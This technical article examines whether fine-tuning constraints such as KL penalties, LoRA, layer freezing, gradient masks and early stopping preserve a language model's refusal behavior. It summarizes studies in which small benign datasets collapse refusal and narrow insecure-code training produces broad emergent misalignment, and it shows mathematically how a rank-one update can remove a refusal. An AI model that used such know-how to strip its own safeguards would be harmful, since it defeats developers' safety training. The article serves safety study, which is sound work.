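# Architectural constraints in fine-tuning as implicit regularizers of alignment

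## What fine-tuning changes and how it can be limited

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned something useful. Developers of large language models fine-tune a general model many times, to teach it to answer in a chat format, decline dangerous requests, solve mathematics problems or work with one company's documents. Each round can damage what the model learned in earlier ones. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. Another is to limit which parameters can change, the directions in which they can change, or how long training lasts. Engineers adopted many of these limits to save memory, and they may or may not also preserve the model's good behavior.

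### Weights, layers and two kinds of training

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Most weights are in large matrices, which are grouped into layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token and passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention uses four matrices (query, key, value and output) to move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

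Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and later stages shape how it responds. The reference model is the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion, whatever the stage, and the update is the change that this fine-tuning makes to the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt x with example answer y, the loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate.

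In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from examples. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. This is on-policy training because the training text comes from the current model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that using the group's average removes the need for a second network to estimate how good an answer should be.

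### How new training undoes old behavior

All of a model's abilities share the same weights, but the loss counts only the examples in the current dataset. If those examples are cooking questions, a training step that improves the cooking answers lowers the loss even if it weakens something else. Researchers call it forgetting when a model loses an earlier ability or behavior this way. Safety researchers most often measure refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request.

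Fine-tuning on harmful data can remove refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported the less expected result that ordinary, benign datasets weaken it too, though to a lesser extent. The damage from benign data looks worse in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), in which Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that draw an answer a judging model rates unsafe. The rate for their aligned models started near 0% and rose to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples. After the same fine-tuning, a model they had trained on SciQ, a set of science questions, lost only about 10% of its accuracy on that set.

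Researchers still disagree about why refusal is so much more fragile than knowledge. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work: that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a sparse set of weights, that models revert toward their pretrained state because pretraining uses far more data than later training, or that certain benign examples resemble the safety data closely enough to override it. A related explanation is that a few outlying examples, whose gradients conflict with refusal, cause the damage. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on high-conflict, low-conflict and random subsets of benign data. All three broke refusal to a comparable degree, so filtering out the high-conflict examples would not have prevented the damage in their experiments.

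In their account, the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer turns that into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer as though that layer were the last. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. They also measured sharpness, roughly how strongly the probability of the right answer responds to a small weight change in the most sensitive direction. In one MLP matrix of the final layer, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold after the 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing any weights, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had erased what safety training taught. "Forgetting" in this setting can therefore mean that a behavior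 has stopped while much of what it relied on remains.

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. The figure rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure code had no similar effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Emergent misalignment is distinct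 from lost refusal: the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, whereas models that the team had trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm varies greatly from one evaluation question to another. Other groups have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). That paper also cites an objection from Minder and colleagues that purely narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign examples.

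### Penalizing divergence from the reference model

The direct way to keep a model close to its reference is to measure how far its outputs have moved and charge for the distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ],

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the answer.

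The KL divergence between the model in training, π, and the reference model, π₀, can be measured in two directions. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over the new model's outputs and becomes large when the new model often gives outputs that the reference would almost never give. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference's outputs and becomes large when the new model almost never gives outputs that the reference favored. In an invented example, the reference refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and fine-tuning moves it to 50% each. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is then 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. If the new model instead always complies, the reverse KL rises only to 4.6, while the forward KL is infinite because the new model gives refusal zero probability.

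An explicit penalty adds one of these quantities to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · KL divergence from the reference model.

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the divergence penalty relative to the training objective. At zero, the reference has no effect on training, and at a large value, the penalty outweighs the benefit of almost any change in behavior. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for SFT. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is reward minus a coefficient (usually β) times the divergence, and Lambert describes the reverse direction as the common choice there. Rather than summing over every possible answer, the software samples one from the current model, looks up the log-probability of each of its tokens under both models and takes the difference, which on average gives the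 reverse KL.

That lookup requires a second forward pass for every batch, this one through the reference model, which normally has to sit in memory as well. Some developers therefore omit the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the paper on training a science and mathematics model of the same name, says the team left it out because the two models together did not fit on the team's two H100 processors. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, the guide to a popular fine-tuning library, gives the penalty coefficient a default of 0.0 for GRPO, and at that setting the library loads no reference model. A user who keeps the default is training without an explicit penalty and may not have thought about it.

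The other limitation is that the divergence is usually measured only on the training data. Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the same data that they fine-tune on, and in reinforcement learning the software computes it on the training prompts and the answers sampled for them. A penalty computed on cooking questions therefore keeps the answers to cooking questions near the reference, but it contains no term for a request to help build a weapon. Guo and colleagues' benign datasets included neither harmful requests nor refusals. A developer could add harmful requests and measure the divergence on them too, but only if someone has thought of them beforehand.

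### Four ways to limit the update

The training setup can also keep a model near its reference without a penalty in the loss, which is called implicit regularization. Lambert uses the term for on-policy reinforcement learning, which tends to preserve earlier abilities better than SFT does. The term also applies to update constraints, which limit which weights may change, in which directions or for how many steps, whenever they keep the model near its reference.

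The best known of them is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a way of making fine-tuning cheaper. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves it untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

Here α is a fixed scaling constant, and the rank r is the maximum number of independent directions the update can have, which the developer chooses in advance. For an input vector x, Ax is a list of r numbers, which B turns into a change in the layer's output. The update therefore has no effect on any part of the input that A maps to zero.

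Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the first forward pass reproduces the reference model exactly. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first step changes only B. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a compressor of gradients because, if A stays at its starting values, each step amounts to the full fine-tuning step compressed to r directions and expanded again. This doesn't limit the size of the update, and even a rank-1 update can be very large if the learning rate is high or training runs long.

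According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has d_in × d_out weights, while its rank-r adapter has r × (d_in + d_out). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They adapted only attention matrices and left the MLPs unchanged, so their experiments combined two constraints, low rank and a limited choice of matrices. They note that as r approaches the full rank of the matrices, LoRA applied throughout the model becomes roughly as expressive as full fine-tuning.

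LoRA also reduces the memory needed for an explicit penalty, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues could therefore compute the divergence with an extra forward pass but hardly any extra memory. The two methods can be used together, and researchers have also tested whether an adapter can replace the penalty.

Freezing layers is an older and simpler idea. The developer divides the weights into a frozen set, which keeps its reference values, and a trainable set. Hu and colleagues report a baseline that trains only the last two layers of GPT-2. When only the top layers are trained, as in this baseline, the layers below still compute exactly what they did in the reference model. Training only the bottom layers changes the inputs to the frozen layers above, which can then produce quite different outputs.

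A gradient mask makes the same choice weight by weight. *GEM* (2025), which describes one method for picking the weights, writes the step as

W ← W − η · (∇L ⊙ M),

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, M is a matrix of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Weights with a zero in M stay where they are, and the result is a sparse update. Freezing is the special case in which whole blocks of M are zero. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) makes this equivalence explicit for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer: zeroing a head's gradient is the same as giving the optimizer only the other heads. In practice the equivalence needs one precaution. Many optimizers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and a mask on the gradient does not stop that.

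Early stopping leaves every weight free and limits the time. After T steps of plain gradient descent,

θ_T = θ₀ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where θ₀ holds the reference weights and each g is the gradient at one step. If no gradient is longer than G, the weights cannot have moved farther than η · T · G. Halving the learning rate tightens that bound as much as halving the number of steps, and in simple models stopping early acts much like a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀. A common reason to stop is a pattern that Lambert describes in reinforcement learning, where the training reward keeps climbing while the quality that users would notice peaks and then declines. Finding the peak requires a measurement, though, and a developer who tracks only accuracy on the new task has no information about refusal.

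The constraints limit different things, as the figures for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix make plain:

| Rule | Numbers in training | Entries of W that can change | Highest possible rank of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 131,072 | 16,777,216 | 16 |
| Mask with 131,072 ones | 131,072 | 131,072 | 4,096 |
| Frozen matrix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
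| Early stopping | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

LoRA and the mask have the same number of trainable parameters, so that count doesn't show how their updates differ. LoRA can change every entry of the matrix, but only in a few coordinated directions, while the mask changes fewer than one entry in a hundred, each independently.

### Limits on weights and limits on behavior

An explicit penalty acts on behavior directly, but only on the inputs used to compute it. An update constraint applies to every input, including requests that nobody anticipated, but it acts on weights and so affects behavior only indirectly. A large change in weights can leave behavior unchanged. For example, doubling the value matrix of an attention layer and halving its output matrix leaves the model's outputs exactly the same if the layer has no bias terms. Guo and colleagues' experiments show the opposite case,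 in which a short round of harmless training turned most refusals into compliance.

*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) compared how far a network's weights moved during training with how far its outputs moved. Distance in weights was only sometimes a good guide to distance in outputs. The ratio between them also changed during training, and the same change in weights generally produced more change in outputs in early epochs (passes through the data). The study used networks learning a task, not aligned language models under fine-tuning, so its ratios may not carry over. But its results show that a small update is not by definition a small change in behavior. An update constraint can therefore serve as a safety measure only if there is some further reason to expect that the updates it permits will leave refusal behavior unchanged on requests that are not in the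 training data.

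## Theory: when a limit on weights limits behavior

For small updates, a standard formula converts a change in weights into a change in behavior. The result depends on the update's direction as well as its length, so limiting only its length, its rank or the training time can still allow a large change in refusal behavior.

### From weights to KL divergence

Let θ₀ be the reference weights and Δ the update, so the fine-tuned model has weights θ₀ + Δ. For one prompt, the forward KL is the average of log π₀(y) − log π(y) over the reference model's answers y. It is zero at Δ = 0, and its slope there is zero too, because a KL divergence is never negative and so has a minimum at that point. The first term that can matter is therefore quadratic, and differentiating twice gives its coefficients. The second derivative of −log π is the matrix ∇log π ∇log πᵀ minus ∇²π/π. Averaging over answers turns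 the subtracted part into the second derivative of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the subtracted part vanishes. What remains is the Fisher information matrix,

F = Σ π₀(y) · ∇log π₀(y) ∇log π₀(y)ᵀ,

and for small updates

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ,

with an error that shrinks like the cube of the update's length. The reverse KL has the same leading term. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, give this expansion for a language model, averaging F over the texts that the model itself generates. Since F has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, they approximate it using the last layer alone.

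ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (∇log π₀(y) · Δ)² over answers y sampled from the reference model, and ∇log π₀(y) · Δ is, to first order, the change in the log-probability of y. The KL is therefore about half the mean squared change in the log-probabilities of those answers. An update of any length that is orthogonal to all of these gradients adds nothing to the KL at this order.

Along a direction in which F has curvature c, an update of length δ gives a KL of about cδ²/2. Two equally long updates along directions with curvatures 100 and 0.01 therefore differ in KL by a factor of 10,000. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that a random update of length δ gives an average KL of δ²/2 times the average curvature over all n weights. If a model has a billion weights, and all the curvature relevant to refusal is spread equally among 1,000 directions,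 a random update gives on average a millionth of the KL of an equally long update within those directions. Random fine-tuning updates would therefore rarely harm safety, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments refusal collapsed after 100 benign examples, which suggests that fine-tuning updates are not random.

F also depends on the prompts it is averaged over, so an explicit penalty computed on the training data controls the quadratic form only for the training prompts. Springer and colleagues instead define F on the prompts that test alignment. They show that if the reference model already behaves exactly as its developers intended on those test prompts, the loss of alignment equals the KL divergence on them.

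They also tried to measure this matrix, working one weight matrix at a time. They compressed the gradients from 100 safe answers to 4,096 dimensions by random projection and found that a few directions carried most of the curvature. Some of that concentration comes from the sample size, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100. They then put the updates from seven fine-tuning datasets into the quadratic form. For full fine-tuning of two small models, the resulting overlap score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. For LoRA, the most widely used update constraint, the score showed no comparably clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters may shift the model's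 dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the reference model a poor guide.

Another difficulty is that directions change during training. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ₀, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, then after a short time t of continuous gradient descent

Δ = −t · g + (t²/2) · H g + smaller terms.

Hg can point partly along directions that matter for refusal even if g is orthogonal to all of them. If it does, the update drifts into those directions by an amount proportional to t². Since KL is quadratic in the update, Springer and colleagues conclude that the damage grows like t⁴. A defense that checks only the first gradient would miss it. The t⁴ rate is less certain than the drift, because their estimate has an error term cubic in the length of the whole update. That length grows in proportion to t, so the error could exceed the t⁴ term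 early in training. They did not measure Hg in a language model, which they say would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

The quadratic formula can also fail when the change in behavior is too large. For a model that refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the log-odds of refusal are z = log[p/(1 − p)]. The Fisher information for z is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Reducing p from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers z by 9.19, so the formula gives a KL of ½ × 0.0099 × 9.19² = 0.42 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The true KL is 4.5 nats, more than ten times as large. The formula underestimates it because it uses only the curvature at the starting point, which is small when the model refuses with near certainty.

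*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) gives bounds on this error. The paper is about attention, but the inequality holds for any softmax probabilities, including next-token probabilities. A softmax exponentiates scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. The true KL lies between two multiples of the quadratic form, and both coefficients approach ½ as R approaches 0. They are 0.48 and 0.52 at R = 0.1, and 0.37 and 0.72 at R = 1. At R = 9.19, as in the refusal example, they are 0.097 and 116, which only places the KL between 0.08 and 97 nats. The Fisher formula is therefore reliable for small drift but not for changes large enough to stop a model from refusing.

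### Early stopping as an approximate penalty

Early stopping has the best-developed theory of the update constraints, because on a quadratic loss every step has an exact formula. Consider one direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature h and its minimum lies some distance from θ₀. A gradient step of size η removes a fraction ηh of the remaining distance. After t steps the fraction left is (1 − ηh)ᵗ, so the weights have covered

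1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ

of the way. Now suppose that the developer trains to the end but adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from θ₀, known as an L2 penalty. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero shows that the weights stop at

h / (h + λ)

of the way. When both fractions are small, they are close to ηht and h/λ, and they agree if λ = 1/(ηt). Ten steps at η = 0.1 thus correspond to a penalty of λ = 1.

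| Curvature h | Fraction covered after 10 steps at η = 0.1 | Fraction covered with a penalty of λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Early stopping matches the penalty closely in flat directions, but in steep ones it restrains the weights less. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) credits the basic result to Bishop in 1995. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the match exact by letting the penalty differ between directions. For ten steps at η = 0.1, their formula gives a penalty of 0.95 where h = 0.1 and 0.54 where h = 1. They also proved that, with infinitesimal steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the coefficients under the matching uniform penalty.

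The calculation applies to fine-tuning as well as to training from zero because it measures every distance from the starting point. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence to a sequence of linear regression tasks, each starting from the solution to the previous one.

Early stopping limits movement according to h, the curvature of the new task's loss, but the effect on refusal depends on F on harmful requests. In the table, the weights move almost all the way along a direction with h = 5 in ten steps, whether or not refusal depends on that direction. An L2 penalty also ignores F, since it penalizes a given distance equally in every direction. A KL penalty computed on harmful requests would penalize movement according to F. Early stopping protects refusal only to the extent that the directions refusal depends on are flat for the new task,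 or that training on the new task doesn't push the weights along them.

The correspondence also weakens when the loss is not quadratic. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied smooth convex losses, which curve upward everywhere but not necessarily at a constant rate. With λ = 1/(ηt) and a small enough step size, the early-stopped and penalized solutions always point within 45 degrees of each other, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. By the Fisher formula, a solution 3.4 times as long in the same direction has nearly 12 times the KL. Wu and colleagues also constructed a logistic regression with only two data points in which the distance between the two solutions grows without limit as training continues, though extremely slowly, however one chooses λ. The loss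 of a language model isn't convex, so the guarantees on angle and length don't carry over.

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, each weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η regardless of the gradient's size, so the fractions in the table no longer apply and flat directions lose much of their protection. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), earlier work by Xie and Li showed that AdamW implicitly limits the largest single weight rather than the sum of squares. That limit applies to the weights themselves, not to their distance from the reference.

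Even that simpler description of Adam depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyzed deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them) on classification tasks. For networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, they proved that no fixed, nonconstant convex function of the weights describes the solutions Adam tends to reach, which rules out every squared norm. A weighted sum of squares does describe them, but its coefficients depend on the path of the particular run. The theorems cover training that continues until the loss approaches zero, so they do not directly describe a run that ends early, but they do show that the L2 picture is not a general property of Adam.

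The learning rate and the number of steps still set a cruder limit. If Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, then 300 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ change no weight by more than about 0.0015. But changing every entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix by 0.0015 gives an update of length 6.1, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

### Why a cap on rank is not a cap on behavior

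An update much shorter than that, and of the lowest possible rank, can reverse a refusal. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal on some request are z = uᵀWx, where W is a weight matrix, x is the vector that enters it and u is the direction in its output that later layers convert into a refusal. The update

ΔW = −9.19 · u xᵀ / (‖u‖² ‖x‖²)

lowers z by exactly 9.19 and so takes refusal from 0.99 to 0.01, at a cost of 4.5 nats. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of u, so its rank is one and the smallest possible LoRA adapter can represent it. Replacing 9.19 with a larger number makes the KL as large as one likes. Other requests shift too, in proportion to how far their vectors overlap with x.

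A rank-one update is also the shortest that can do this. The change in z equals the sum of the entries of ΔW, each multiplied by the matching entry of u xᵀ. For a given length of ΔW, that sum is largest in magnitude when ΔW is a multiple of u xᵀ. A cap on rank therefore still allows the shortest update that removes a particular refusal. As an invented but plausible example, let W be 4096 by 4096 with entries of typical size 1/64, let x have entries of typical size 1 and let u have length 1. Then x has length 64, W has length 64 and the update has length 0.14, about 0.2% of the length of W.

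High rank doesn't imply a large change in behavior. The doubling of the value matrix and halving of the output matrix described earlier cancel out, yet they amount to a full-rank update whenever the matrices have full rank. An update to a single square matrix can't have full rank if it leaves some nonzero input unaffected. But if the inputs of interest span 100 of 4,096 directions, an update can have a rank of up to 3,996 and still have no effect on any of them. Conangla Planes describes a related case in which the largest component of an update points in a direction that the task's inputs never use. Ranking components by size would favor that one over a smaller component that is active on nearly every input and produces the entire effect.

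Low rank limits which targets an adapter can reach. Conangla Planes supposes that a developer already has a high-rank update to the query matrix of one attention head and asks how closely an update of rank r can reproduce its attention pattern. This depends on how much of the high-rank update remains after the best r directions are removed, weighted by how strongly the task's queries and keys use the remaining directions. If the weighted remainder is large, no adapter of that rank can match the target closely. The guarantee is loose. In one of the paper's examples, the upper and lower bounds on the error can differ by a factor of about 20,000. The guarantee covers only attention inside one head, and later layers may amplify or cancel its effects. It also limits how close the adapter can get to a target, whereas safety would require a limit on how far it can move from the reference. A low-rank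 adapter may fail to learn a complicated new skill and still learn to comply with harmful requests, if complying takes only a few directions.

### A bound that depends on rank

Any theorem that links rank to drift must therefore assume something about the size of the adapter's matrices. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) make such assumptions and derive an upper bound on the KL that grows with rank. A separate theorem, about policy gradients finding the solution nearest to the reference in KL, concerns the training method and involves no limit on rank.

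Rottman and colleagues model a single layer with k inputs and d outputs. The layer has a frozen matrix W₀ and an adapter BA, which produce scores z = (W₀ + BA)x, and a sigmoid turns each score into a probability. They train A and B on a binary classification loss, using plain gradient descent with a fixed step size η. They assume that the inputs and the starting entries of A and B are random with mean zero and variance one, and that the gradient with respect to the scores never exceeds a bound G.

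The proof begins with the change in the scores, dropping terms of order η²:

Δz ≈ B₀ ΔA x + ΔB A₀ x,

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices. A sigmoid's log-probability never changes by more than its score does. If M is the largest change in any log-probability, the KL is at most M · e^M, so it is enough to bound Δz. The gradient for A is proportional to B and the gradient for B is proportional to A, which means that the two matrices can feed each other's growth. Rottman and colleagues limit that growth with an inequality that works like compound interest, multiplying the starting sizes by at most (1 + η√k·G)ᵗ after t steps. Random matrix theory then gives the starting sizes, about √r + √k for A₀ and √d + √r for B₀. The final bound is

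KL ≲ Q · e^Q, with Q = C · (2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k·G·t·(1 + η√k·G)ᵗ.

Rottman and colleagues present this as a heuristic and do not claim that it gives numerical predictions for real models. They note that a transformer's many layers can amplify an early change, that language models use a softmax instead of separate sigmoids, and that AdamW takes different steps from plain gradient descent. They also note that the bound becomes uninformative once the model has moved far from the reference.

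Q depends only weakly on rank. With d = k = 2048, the squared bracket is about 8,930 at rank 4 and 12,800 at rank 128, so a 32-fold increase in rank raises Q about 1.4 times. The full matrix's dimensions dominate the bracket, since √d + √k is 90.5. Doubling the number of steps raises Q more, because C contains t both as a factor and as an exponent. With G = 1 and the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ from the team's experiments, going from the 300 steps they used to 600 multiplies Q by 2.1.

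At those settings, Q is 649 at rank 4, and the bound on the KL is 649 times e⁶⁴⁹, which is too large for any training run to violate. The KL did rise with rank in the team's GRPO runs, but a bound this large does not explain the increase.

The argument that rank is the mechanism has another weakness. Rottman and colleagues attribute the effect to a factor of √r in an intermediate step, where they bound the length of a matrix times a vector by √r times the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) times the vector's length. By the definition of the largest singular value, the same inequality holds without the √r, so the factor comes from a loose estimate and not from a property of low-rank updates. The final formula omits both this factor and a factor of √k that the proof does need for the length of the test input. Restoring √k would multiply Q by another 45.

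Standard LoRA also violates the assumption that B starts at random values, because it starts B at zero. Setting B₀ to zero in the bound reduces Q to a quarter of its value when d = k, or 162 at rank 4, which is still far too large to be useful. Initialization also affects training. *The Impact of Initialization* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compared the usual choice with its reverse, in which A starts at zero and B is random. The product BA starts at zero in both cases, but the two versions train differently and have different best learning rates.

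The bound leaves out LoRA's scaling factor too, and that factor can reverse the predicted effect of rank. Write the adapter as s·BA, with B starting at zero, and let D be the gradient with respect to the full matrix. One step of plain gradient descent changes B by −ηs·DAᵀ and therefore changes the full matrix by

ΔW = −ηs² · D AᵀA.

If the entries of A are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average of AᵀA is rσ² times the identity matrix. With s = 1, as in Rottman and colleagues' model, the average first step is proportional to r. With the standard s = α/r and a fixed α, it is proportional to 1/r, so the first step moves the weights 1/32 as far, on average, for an adapter of rank 128 as for one of rank 4. With s = α/√r, the average first step does not depend on rank.

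Published work on training speed supports this. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that the usual scaling factor slows learning so much at high ranks that large adapters perform no differently from very small ones. It suggests that this may have misled Hu and colleagues into concluding that very low ranks are enough. With Adam, the size of a step in B no longer depends on s, so one factor of 1/r remains and roughly cancels the growth from summing over r directions. *LoRA Without Regret*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines tested LoRA against full fine-tuning, reports that the 1/r factor makes the best learning rate approximately independent of rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, treat rank, initialization and learning rate as jointly determining how an adapter trains.

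Raising the rank while keeping every other setting fixed may therefore increase drift, reduce it or leave it about the same, depending on the optimizer and on s. The conflicting experimental results are consistent with this. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that high-rank LoRA could abruptly collapse in GRPO training, whereas Thinking Machines had reported no such collapse. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the difference to the combined effect of batch size, training length, learning-rate schedule and other optimization settings, rather than to a single rank above which adapters become unstable.

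## Weight measurements: what predicts forgetting

Subtracting the reference model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows how fine-tuning changed each weight. Several groups have made this comparison, partly to learn why reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier abilities better than SFT. If the reason is that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights, then a constraint that keeps most weights fixed should also preserve those abilities.

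### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no SFT beforehand, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. The team counted direct preference optimization (DPO) as reinforcement learning, although it trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers and generates no text.

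Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models, so they looked more like the product of a gradient mask than of a low-rank adapter.

To find out whether the unchanged weights mattered, the team recorded which weights had changed by the end of a training run, then repeated the run from the same starting model, updating only those weights. They did this for DPO and PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. In the repeated runs, 94.0% of all weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME ended within 10⁻⁵ of their values in the original runs, and all of them ended within 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻⁴ tolerance is lenient, since a weight counted as changed once it had moved by more than 10⁻⁵. The retrained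 PRIME model solved 72.2% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. However, the team selected the weights using a finished run, so a developer can't learn from this experiment which weights to free in advance.

The sparsity of the updates depended much more on the source of the training text than on explicit penalties. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A GRPO-style run on one of Alibaba's Qwen models left 69.8% unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, also had little effect. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that sparse updates might explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities, but they did not measure forgetting.

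Their percentages also depend on the tolerance used to decide whether a value changed. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the share of unchanged values falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for the model at the top of their range and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but it hardly changes for the model at the bottom.

### Rounding in bfloat16

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with roughly the same range as the standard 32-bit format, float32, but far less precision. Bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps widen as numbers get larger. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.000122, and three neighboring values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014.

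Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 0.02002 and each training step raises it by 0.000003. The first step gives about 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.02002. If the software keeps only the rounded value, every step starts from the same place and the weight never moves. Software that keeps a float32 master copy adds the steps up, and the bfloat16 value jumps to 0.02014 on the 21st step. With a learning rate ten times as high, it would jump on the third. A weight near 0.0002, where neighboring bfloat16 values are less than 0.000001 apart, changes on the first step in either case. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training directly in bfloat16 needs larger learning rates to make up for the steps lost to rounding.

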